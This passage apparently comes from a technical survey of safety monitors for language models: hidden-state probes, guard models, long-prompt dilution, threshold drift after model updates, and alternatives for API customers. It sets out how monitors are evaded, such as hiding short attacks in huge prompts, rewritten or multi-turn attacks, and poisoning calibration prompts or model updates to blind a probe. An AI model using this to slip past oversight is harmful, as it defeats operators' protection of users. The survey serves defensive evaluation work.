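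Counting operations understates the delay, because the software also has to collect the hidden states from memory. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed their probes on Llama-3.2-3B, with one request at a time and one token of output:

| Set-up | Average time per request | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With simple pooling | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a learned weighting of tokens and layers | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
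| With a larger attention-based probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), then Llama-3.2-3B | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

Even the simplest probe, with about 3,000 parameters, added 12% to the time. The largest added 52%, still far less than the separate guard. These percentages would probably be smaller in ordinary use, since the protected model was small and wrote only one token. The guard was also larger than the model it protected, so it would add a smaller percentage to the time of a larger model.

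### Results on open models

Three studies of Llama models tested probes in different ways.

Khatri and colleagues built the simplest of the three readouts. They took the hidden state of the last token at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and passed it through a six-layer neural network. The network has 12.6 million parameters by their count, although the layer sizes they list add up to about 13.9 million. They trained and tested it on three public datasets:

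| Dataset | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

The 99% result is based on only the roughly 100,000 direct requests among WildJailbreak's approximately 261,000 prompts. The team left out prompts that disguise a harmful request and harmless prompts that look like attacks, which were the cases where text moderators struggled most in BELLS-O. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe can detect jailbreaks.

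The other two results are more informative. On BeaverTails, the probe came close to WildGuard (F1 84.4%) but was well behind BeaverDam (89.9%), the best guard in the comparison. On AEGIS 2.0, it beat WildGuard (81.9%) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3%). The team took the guards' scores from other papers instead of running the guards themselves. The probe had also trained on examples labelled under the same rules as the test examples, an advantage WildGuard probably lacked. The paper describes the rival guards as over 1,000 times larger than the probe, but a 7-billion-parameter guard such as WildGuard is only about 500 times larger.

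Khatri and colleagues used one token and one layer, so their probe could miss signals elsewhere in the text or the model. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested whether it helps to use all of them. Their probes first combine the tokens within each layer into one vector and then combine the layers' vectors. They tried three ways of combining:

- Pooling takes the average or the maximum of each number across tokens and then across layers.
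- A scoring gate learns how much each token and each layer should count, with about 100,000 parameters.
- Self-attention lets the vectors influence one another before the probe pools them, with about 35 million parameters.

The table gives their F1 on two public sets of requests, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. The last column is for probes trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat.

| Method | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat, after training on WildGuardMix |
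|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 73.5% | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Scoring gate | 80.5% | 86.0% | 64.8% |
| Self-attention | 84.5% | 88.6% | 72.9% |
| WildGuard | – | 88.9% | 70.8% |

The largest probe nearly matched WildGuard on WildGuardMix, although it used the hidden states of a model with only 3 billion parameters. The last column is a fairer comparison with guards that had not trained on ToxicChat, because the probes had not trained on it either. All three probes did much worse there than when they trained on ToxicChat, but the largest still scored slightly above WildGuard. WildGuard's scores come from another paper, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

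An F1 of 80% still leaves many errors. In one set of results on ToxicChat, the probe with the scoring gate caught 284 of 362 toxic requests (78%) and wrongly flagged 46 of 2,491 harmless ones (1.8%). At these rates, if 100 of 1,000,000 requests were harmful, the probe would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag about 18,000 harmless ones.

The gate's weights, which indicate how much each layer mattered, were spread over layers 17 to 28 for toxic requests that the probe caught, but fell mostly on the last two layers for harmless ones. This supports using several layers, since using only one would discard some of the signal.

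McKenzie and colleagues tested probes designed to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where a mistake could cause serious harm. This target is broader than harmful content. A patient asking for medical advice is in a high-stakes conversation without doing anything wrong, so an operator would usually respond to a flag with extra care or a closer check.

They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, after removing ambiguous ones and those in which a few words gave away the answer. The test sets came from other sources and included medical notes, mental-health posts, tool use and attempts to misuse a chatbot. GPT-4o labelled these too, and they again removed the ambiguous cases, which made the test easier than real traffic.

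Three of the six pooling rules tested did best: attention pooling, the plain mean, and an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. Using only the last token consistently did poorly. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, better than fine-tuned text classifiers with 1 and 12 billion parameters. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better still.

The probes are weaker at strict thresholds than their AUROC suggests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors are accurate enough to act alone where false positives affect users directly. They recommend using a probe to choose which conversations a larger model should check.

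They also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to look for mistakes. A prompt about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" was flagged, but not after they removed the word "emergency". A harmful request could score lower if it used ethical-sounding wording, such as "responsible money laundering", or if it came after a harmless request about a holiday in Barcelona. Text classifiers that react to keywords make similar mistakes, so access to hidden states does not by itself remove the problem.

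Retraining the probe with 32 more labelled conversations from the kind of traffic it would face raised its accuracy markedly, and with further examples it overtook the best prompted model. The fine-tuned text classifiers did not get the same extra examples, so the probe's advantage may come more from the local data than from the method.

### Who can run a probe

Only the provider of a closed-weight model or someone self-hosting an open-weight one can run a probe, because APIs do not return hidden states to customers.

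Self-hosters need little extra equipment. Meyoyan and Del Corro ran all their experiments on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Larger models need more. McKenzie and colleagues rented two H100 cards to compute the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B, and training the probes then took up to two hours on one smaller card. Computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments and the text classifiers they trained for comparison.

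A self-hoster also has to write the rules, collect the labelled conversations, and decide what a flag should trigger. A probe returns only a score, so it can't explain a refusal to the user or show a moderator which rule a request broke. Adding a harm category requires new labels and retraining, whereas an operator of Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the question or the policy. A probe also works only with the model it was fitted to, so changing the model can mean refitting the probe.

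Saved hidden states need the same protection as the conversations they come from. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that these states may encode sensitive information from users' prompts, and recommend restricting access to the files and deleting them after a limited time.

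## How probes fail when the traffic or the model changes

Operators usually train a probe once, on one model's hidden states for one collection of conversations, and then freeze its weights and threshold. The probe can fail when users start sending text unlike the training examples, or when the operator replaces the model.

### Short attacks in very long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several code repositories. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short requests and 41 multi-turn conversations. They then tested them on text that deliberately differed from the training data:

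- The ordinary requests came from a different Google product than those in training, and all of them concerned coding.
- Long harmless prompts combined a coding request with code from public repositories, for an average of more than 900,000 tokens.
- Long attacks placed a harmful request at the start of such code, at the end, or just before the last repository.
- Multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious over several turns.
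- Jailbroken attacks applied known jailbreaks to short harmful requests.
- For rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each harmful request into a story where it seemed natural.

They also used short attacks without any disguise, and two sets of harmless security questions, one of single requests and one of longer conversations. To compare methods on one scale, they combined the errors into a weighted score:

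error = (50A + 2B + 5C) / 57.

A is the average share of short and long ordinary requests flagged, B is the average share of harmless security questions flagged, and C is the average share of attacks missed across the five kinds of attack. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
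|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention pooling, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
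| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the harmful part. Suppose every harmless token scores −2, each token of a 50-token attack scores 8, and the threshold is 0. In a 200-token prompt, the mean is 0.5 and the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is −1.9994, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the attack, so the probe misses it.

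Attention pooling has the same weakness in longer prompts. Suppose the probe gives each attack token 148 times the weight of a harmless one (a difference of 5 in q·x). The 50 attack tokens then carry 89% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.8% in a 900,000-token prompt.

When a probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token, harmless tokens can't lower the score, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token ones. Several of the probes that Kramár and colleagues built on single-token maxima caught nearly every long attack, but one of them flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts and another flagged 44.0%.

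The selected probe instead slides a 10-token window along the text, applies attention pooling inside each window, and keeps the highest result. An attack longer than 10 tokens fills at least one window, so the surrounding code can't dilute it. A single harmless token with an unusually high score usually has to outweigh its nine neighbours in the window.

The windowed probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. The 3.0% is based on few cases. Kramár and colleagues removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, which left 436 of 2,147, and the published rates are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks. If the test set was that size, the probe missed seven attacks, and at 95% confidence its true miss rate could be from about 1.5% to 6%.

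Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as training on short ones but cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states of long prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. In a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's hidden states for a million-token prompt take about 8 GB.

Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public datasets where the test texts resembled the training texts. Ordinary attention pooling had the highest median AUROC of all their designs on these datasets, at 0.983. An operator who tested only on such data would have chosen this design, which misses 87.9% of long attacks.

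### How the probes compare with Gemini as a judge

The selected probe had a higher weighted error (2.64%) than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). But it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, and passing its uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone. On its own, the probe flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash (9.1% on average, against 16.9%), but it missed more attacks (16.5% against 11.5%) and flagged about twice as many ordinary requests (1.0% against 0.5%).

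Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from random starting values and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Another 100 runs could have produced a noticeably better or worse selected probe. When they simulated repeating this process, the selected probe beat ordinary attention pooling in more than 99.6% of the repeats.

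It beat a design from AlphaEvolve in only 51% of the same simulations. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The best one also takes maxima over tokens. It missed 4.8% of the long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.53%. But long prompts counted towards the score that guided the search, so its results are weaker evidence that a probe can handle long text without any exposure to it.

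The ranking of the methods also depends on the weights in the score. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, and Kramár and colleagues chose separate thresholds for it. The selected probe then had an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. They dropped that version because it led to very high miss rates. For example, the selected probe missed 69.6% of the rewritten attacks.

Windows help only when the harmful text is short and explicit. The selected probe missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, in each case about twice the share that Flash missed. The multi-turn result may be due to the probe's training data, which contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

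### Comparing long prompts with short examples

Long prompts cause trouble even for guards that read hidden states without training a classifier. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested a guard that stores the hidden states of 50 harmless and 50 harmful example prompts. For each new prompt, the guard takes the last token's hidden state at nine layers and finds the 13 most similar stored examples at each layer. The score is the share of those neighbours that are harmful, with closer neighbours and more informative layers counting more.

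On Aegis 2.0, the guard's AUROC averaged 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens but only 0.554, barely better than chance, for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. The averages cover two open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters each.

One cause is that the stored examples were all short. The last token's hidden state changes systematically as a prompt gets longer, so a long harmless prompt can end up far from every short harmless example. Ronchetti added a second bank of long examples and chose between the banks by prompt length, which raised the AUROC on long prompts to 0.722.

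Another cause is dilution, because a single vector has to represent thousands of tokens. Ronchetti scored the hidden state at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, similar to how Kramár and colleagues took a maximum over windows. This raised the AUROC to 0.828. Neither change needs another run of the model.

Both changes together barely helped with a different task, judging whether an answer agrees with a source passage. AUROC had fallen from 0.994 on short inputs to 0.556 on long ones, and the changes raised it only to 0.562. The answer comes at the end of the prompt, so the hidden states at earlier tokens contain no information about it.

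The audit also suggests that hidden states are not always the better signal. The guard's optional second part is a small text-embedding model that processes only the first 256 tokens. On long harmful prompts, this model alone had an AUROC of 0.894 once it had long examples to compare with, higher than any version based on hidden states. The opening was enough because harmful topics ran through the whole of these prompts. The embedding model would miss an attack placed in the middle of a code repository. Ronchetti tested prompts of at most about 6,500 tokens and reported only AUROC, so the results don't show how many false alarms the guard would raise at a fixed threshold.

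### A new model behind an old threshold

Replacing the protected model changes its hidden states even if users keep sending the same text, though some changes do little harm to probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes trained on two open-weight models and tested them after common modifications to the models. Quantisation, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests, whereas fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

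A probe's threshold can stop working even if its AUROC stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on public models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They applied the same probe and threshold to a later public version of each model. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for 18 cases in total.

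The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B went from its base version, which only continues text, to its chat version. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, and that drop of 0.0058 was the largest change in AUROC, in either direction, across the 18 cases.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33. An update then adds 1.3 to every score.

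| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmless prompts | 0 | 1.3 |
| Mean score, harmful prompts | 2 | 3.3 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False-positive rate at 2.33 | 1% | 15% |
| Detection rate at 2.33 | 37% | 83% |

Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. But the threshold stays at 2.33 while the scores move past it. The real Mistral-7B update looked much like this, and the detection rate rose from 39.6% to 79.1%.

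Scores can also shift down. When Mistral-7B's chat version went from v0.1 to v0.2, the false-positive rate fell to roughly a twentieth of what it had been, and the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator might notice only the drop in false alarms.

The spread of the scores matters as well as their average. In the example, raising the standard deviation of the harmless scores from 1 to 1.5 without changing their average would increase the false-positive rate to 6%. When Shire and Kim modelled both changes, their predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of 63 tests, compared with 73.0% when they modelled only the shift in the average.

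The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The first nine cases probably overstate the risk for most operators, since nearly all of them go from a base model to a chat model and few services would deploy a probe on a base model.

Four of those nine are updates from one released chat model to the next, the change an operator is most likely to make. The false-positive rate more than doubled from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, fell sharply for Mistral, and stayed close to its target for Qwen and Phi. The Llama update also added default text around each request, so the new weights may not be the only cause of the increase. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, and Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed service.

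### Resetting the threshold

An operator can check for this problem without labelling any new data:

1. Keep the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, for example 1,000 of them.
2. After an update, run them through the new model and score them with the old probe.
3. Count how many reach the old threshold. At a 1% target, the count should be about 10.
4. If it is far off, move the threshold to the score that about 10 of the 1,000 prompts reach.

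Shire and Kim tested the check on the first group of updates, at many layers of each model. Rescoring stored prompts identified 93.6% of the tests in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and gave false alarms in 11.4% of the others. A rule based on AUROC identified 1.9% of the tests with such a change.

Resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine of the first cases, but it doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral-7B update from base to chat model, the reset probe detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before it.

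The method works less well at strict false-alarm targets. At a target of 0.05%, an operator should expect one flagged prompt per 2,000, so a threshold based on about 10 flagged prompts needs 20,000 stored ones. The stored prompts must also resemble current harmless traffic. An operator can't use a collection of short requests to estimate false alarms on long documents.

An attacker who can add to the stored prompts can make the probe miss almost all harmful prompts. Shire and Kim made 10 of the 1,000 stored prompts harmful ones with very high scores. These used up the 1% allowance and pushed the new threshold above the scores of nearly every other prompt, so the probe detected only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

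Testing a probe on harmless prompts also can't reveal whether it still detects every kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five attempts without triggering the checks on AUROC or harmless prompts. Rescoring 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss, though the attacker had not tried to evade that check.

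Another possible repair is to translate the new model's hidden states back into the old model's. An operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fits a map between the two sets of hidden states, and applies it before the probe. Duan found that this repaired all 111 damaged probes in one set of tests, judged by AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried it, the false-positive rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases with one type of map and in 13 of 27 with another. Operators should therefore still measure the false-positive rate after this repair.

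### Text guards under the same changes

A guard model that reads only text does not need refitting when the protected model's weights change, because its own weights stay the same. This suits API customers, whose provider may replace the model on its own schedule. Checks on requests are the most stable, since the new model does not directly affect what users type.

Checks on answers are less stable because the new model may write longer answers, format them differently, or show reasoning that the old model didn't. Llama Guard 4's weak results on reasoning traces suggest how much unfamiliar text can affect a guard. As with a probe, an operator can rescore a sample of harmless answers from the new model and adjust the guard's threshold if it has one.

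These guards, too, miss more harmful content in long text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guards, counting different modes of the same model separately, on short harmful texts hidden in neutral Wikipedia passages of about 250 to 32,000 words. The average detection rate fell by about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. Qwen3Guard in strict mode fell from 87.9% to 33.5%, and Llama Guard 4 from 55.5% to 7.3%. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest drop, from 83.7% to 68.9%.

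Most of the decline came from neutral text diluting the harmful text. The average detection rate fell from 76.0% to 25.1% when the team used neutral text as filler, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% when they filled the whole length with copies of the harmful text. Inside six of the guards, the share of attention on the harmful passage shrank by a factor of 3 to 5 as the neutral text grew.

Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one improved the average result of those six guards by 22% across five benchmarks. As with taking the maximum score over many tokens, each extra chunk adds a chance of a false alarm, so an operator who checks long documents this way needs a much stricter threshold for each chunk.

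## What an API customer can use in place of hidden states

Closed APIs do not return hidden states, so a customer can put a text guard around any closed model but cannot attach a probe to it. The customer can use four substitutes, each with a limitation.

| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a separate open-weight model's hidden states | Text of the request, the answer or both | A score | How the protected model interprets the same text |
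| Token probabilities | The request | The chances of a few possible first tokens, where the API returns them | Everything after the opening, and most of the vocabulary |
| The provider's filters | The request, sent as usual | A block, an error or a stop reason | Content that the provider allows but the customer doesn't |
| The protected model as judge | The conversation and a question about it | A label or a grade | Harm that the model has learned, or been persuaded, to accept |

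### Prototypes in another model's hidden states

A customer can download an open-weight model, run each request through it, and train a classifier on its hidden states, without using the open model to answer the user.

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a classifier of this kind from averages:

1. Run labelled safe and harmful prompts through the model and record the last token's hidden state at every layer.
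2. At each layer, average the safe hidden states into one vector and the harmful ones into another. These two vectors are the prototypes.
3. Measure how widely the hidden states spread around their prototypes. The result is a covariance matrix, Σ, which both classes share.
4. For a new prompt, compute the distance to each prototype and convert the distances into a probability of harm for that layer.
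5. Combine the layers' probabilities using learned weights. A penalty during training pushes many weights to zero, which drops those layers.

The method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread into account. For a hidden state h and a prototype μ, it is

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

If the numbers in the hidden state vary independently, this means dividing each difference by that number's standard deviation before squaring and adding.

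Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The safe prototype is (0, 0) and the harmful one is (4, 2). In both classes, the standard deviation is 4 for the first number and 0.5 for the second. A new prompt has the hidden state (4, 0.5).

| | Distance to safe prototype | Distance to harmful prototype | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.0 | √(0² + 1.5²) = 1.5 | Harmful |
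| Mahalanobis distance | √((4/4)² + (0.5/0.5)²) = 1.4 | √((0/4)² + (1.5/0.5)²) = 3.0 | Safe |

The gap of 4 in the first number is only one standard deviation because that number varies so much, while the gap of 1.5 in the second number is three standard deviations.

Because the two classes share a covariance matrix, a weighted sum is enough to find the nearer prototype. The weights are Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the prototypes, here (0.25, 8), and the constant is −8.5. The new prompt scores 0.25 × 4 + 8 × 0.5 − 8.5 = −3.5, which is below zero, so it is classified as safe. Each layer's classifier has a linear boundary, like a linear probe, but its weights come from averages instead of gradual training, so the calculation is fast even on an ordinary processor.

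Using the Mahalanobis distance instead of the ordinary one raised the average F1 on Llama-3.1-8B's last layer from 77.2% to 86.3%, and adding other layers raised it to 88.3%.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix and tested on eight sets of prompts. The last row is calculated from the numbers of safe and harmful prompts in each set.

| Moderator | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Prototypes on OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) | 90.2% |
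| WildGuard (7 billion) | 88.9% |
| Prototypes on Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 88.3% |
| Prototypes on OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 86.7% |
| Prototypes on Qwen3 (8 billion) | 86.0% |
| Granite Guardian (8 billion) | 85.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 79.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 73.1% |
| Flagging every prompt | 70.8% |

Flagging every prompt scores this well because two of the eight sets contain no harmless prompts and a third set has only 210 out of 2,210. The lead over WildGuard is also narrow, and nearly two thirds of it comes from one set, ToxicChat. WildGuard beat the prototypes on the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of similar size.

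On seven collections of harmless prompts, the OLMo 2 version wrongly flagged 0.8% on average, and 1.5% of everyday instructions. The rate of false flags can depend heavily on the choice of open model. With a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason, the same method flagged 51% of harmless exam questions, although its average F1 on the harmful sets was an unremarkable 85.2%. A customer would discover this problem only by testing on harmless traffic.

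### What still works in front of someone else's model

These scores come from labelled texts and don't depend on any protected model, so they apply to a filter in front of a closed API. Chrabąszcz and colleagues put the extra computation at under 0.001% of the work of processing the prompt, but this assumes that the protected model has already produced the hidden states. An API customer can't access those, so they have to run the open model for every request. At two operations per parameter per token, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 2.8 trillion operations for a 200-token request, roughly as much as a guard of the same size that answers with one token. The 1-billion-parameter version needs about a seventh of that and scores 3.5 points lower on F1.

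The paper also uses the prototypes to decide when to adjust the protected model's hidden states towards safer answers. That requires access to the hidden states while the model runs, so an API customer can only block the request or send a fixed refusal.

Fixed refusals helped most when the protected model was more vulnerable to attack. On WildGuardMix, they cut the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer from 78.3% to 15.9% on Mistral-7B, but only from 20.8% to 14.6% on OLMo 2. False refusals on Mistral rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. Each filter in this test used the protected model's own hidden states, so a customer can't assume the same results from a filter that lacks access to them.

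The main attraction for a customer is the small amount of data needed. With 1,000 labelled prompts, the OLMo 2 version averaged 87.1%, so a business could train it on examples of its own rules. Chen found that specialising a different small classifier in legal and compliance questions lowered its accuracy on general safety questions from 60.3% to 56.8%. Mixing general examples back into the training raised it to about 64–65%.

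### SIREN: choosing numbers across layers

Prototypes use the last token's whole hidden state. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a system that averages the hidden states over all tokens and keeps only the numbers that help detect harm, called safety neurons.

1. At each layer, train a linear probe on the averaged hidden state, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
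2. Express the size of each weight as a share of the layer's total, and keep the largest until their sum passes a limit. With shares of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08 and a limit of 0.6, SIREN keeps the first two numbers.
3. Weight each layer by its probe's F1 on validation data. The weight is (F − F_min) / (F_max − F_min), where F_min and F_max are the lowest and highest F1 of any layer. Layers with an F1 of 70%, 74% and 79% get weights of 0, 0.44 and 1.
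4. Join the chosen numbers from all layers, multiplied by their layer's weight, and train a small neural network on the result.

With a limit of 0.6 on Llama-3.2-1B, SIREN kept 571 of about 32,700 numbers and had an average F1 of 84.0%, compared with 85.7% when it kept them all.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built from the same open models, using seven test sets that cover requests and answers.

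| Open model | SIREN | Guard built from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 81.7% (Qwen3Guard) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 83.4% (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7% | 70.7% (Llama Guard 3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 77.0% (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN had an advantage because it trained on the training portions of all seven datasets and could learn each one's labelling rules. Its lead over Qwen3Guard-4B shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.7 without OpenAI's moderation set, where it scored 91.2% against 78.3%. Qwen3Guard did better on ToxicChat and WildGuard.

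SIREN also beat the guards on a harder test using reasoning traces, which were not in its training data. Its average lead was 11.2 F1 points in the 8-billion-parameter comparison.

These figures are not comparable with those for the prototypes, because Jiao and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones. A moderator with an F1 of 60% on harmful items and 97% on harmless ones would have a macro F1 of 78.5%.

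SIREN can run entirely as a stand-alone filter because it needs only text and an unmodified open model. Training it on Qwen3-4B took six hours on one A100 graphics card. A guard model that stores its earlier computation processes only about three extra tokens after a 200-token request, so writing the verdict should add roughly 2% to its computation. The SIREN paper also assumes this storage, but estimates that a guard needs about four times as much computation as SIREN because it has to write four tokens.

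Averaging over all tokens could also work poorly on long documents because it dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, as happened with the averaging probes in Google's tests.

### Reading the first tokens of an answer

Token probabilities come from the protected model itself, so they carry some information about how it interpreted the request. The simplest check is whether the model came close to refusing. If "Sorry" had a 15% chance of being the first word, the customer could send the exchange for review even though the model answered. The first token can be ambiguous, however, because "I" can begin either "I can't help with that" or "I'd be happy to".

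*Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) learns which tokens matter instead of choosing them by hand. It takes the probability p of every possible first token of the response, converts it to log-odds, ln(p) − ln(1 − p), and rescales the results to a fixed mean and spread. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each token, and most of the weights are zero. The method needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so a customer who sees them for only a few tokens can't run it on a closed model.

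*Prefix Probing* (2025) compares how likely a model is to begin its reply with a refusal or an agreement. It averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each opening, then averages these scores separately for a set of refusals and a set of agreements. Suppose the three tokens of a refusal have probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, and those of an agreement have 0.05, 0.8 and 0.5. The average log-probabilities are −0.41 and −1.30, so the refusal scores higher, which suggests a harmful request. An API that returns log-probabilities only for the written tokens and a few alternatives does not provide all these numbers. If the model starts to agree, the customer does not get the probabilities of the refusal's second and third tokens.

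A check based on confidence needs less. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use the probability of the likeliest first token, which they expected to be lower for jailbreaks than for ordinary requests. They add two adjustments:

- They put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the request. It tends to raise confidence more on harmless requests than on jailbreaks.
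- They divide the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. For example, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 0.73, while 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses.

Without the adjustments, confidence was an unreliable signal. Against AutoDAN, a method that generates jailbreaks automatically, its AUROC was 0.87 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but 0.16 on Vicuna, which is the same size. A value that far below 0.5 means Vicuna was usually more confident on jailbreaks than on harmless requests. With both adjustments, the AUROC was 0.96 on Llama 2 and 0.80 on Vicuna.

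The same team tested ChatGPT-3.5 using probabilities from its API and got an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 on attacks made for other models. A customer could therefore once run the check on a closed model, but ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old. An attacker with full access to Vicuna and the detector reduced the AUROC to 0.48, no better than chance.

### Grading a request with number tokens

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a model for a grade and read the probabilities of the number tokens instead of the grade it writes. One prompt asks how malicious the request is on a scale from 0 to 100, and another asks how harmless it is. Each prompt includes graded examples. The score is

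s = 0.5 × M + 0.5 × (100 − H),

where M and H are the average grades, weighted by probability. If the model gives 80 a probability of 0.7 and 60 a probability of 0.3, M is 74. If it splits evenly between 20 and 40 on harmlessness, H is 30. The score is 72, above the default threshold of 50, so the system blocks the request.

On Llama-3-8B, 2.5% of attack prompts from six families passed the check, and it blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts. Removing parts of the method had large effects:

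| Version | Attacks let through | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| No graded examples | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Maliciousness question only | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Harmlessness question only | 48.5% | 0.2% |

Attacks in several languages were the hardest to catch, and 11.8% of them got past the check. The protected model grades requests by default, but a separate model can do so instead. Using a separate model suits a customer whose API returns no probabilities, though the score then reflects that model's judgment. The method checks only requests, not answers, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on open models.

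### Which APIs return probabilities

OpenAI returns log-probabilities for only some of its recent models, and only when reasoning is off. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns none. Google's cloud platform returned them for some Gemini models in 2025.

A customer may therefore have to choose between a model's full reasoning ability and access to its probabilities. Checks that depend on these probabilities are also risky to build on, because a provider can withdraw access when it releases the next model. A customer who still has access should store some harmless requests and use them to recheck the threshold after each update, as a self-hoster would for a probe.

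### What the provider's filters reveal

The provider may run its own classifiers whether or not the customer adds a filter. The settings below are from 2025, and providers can change them.

| Service | What the customer could change | What came back after a block |
|---|---|---|
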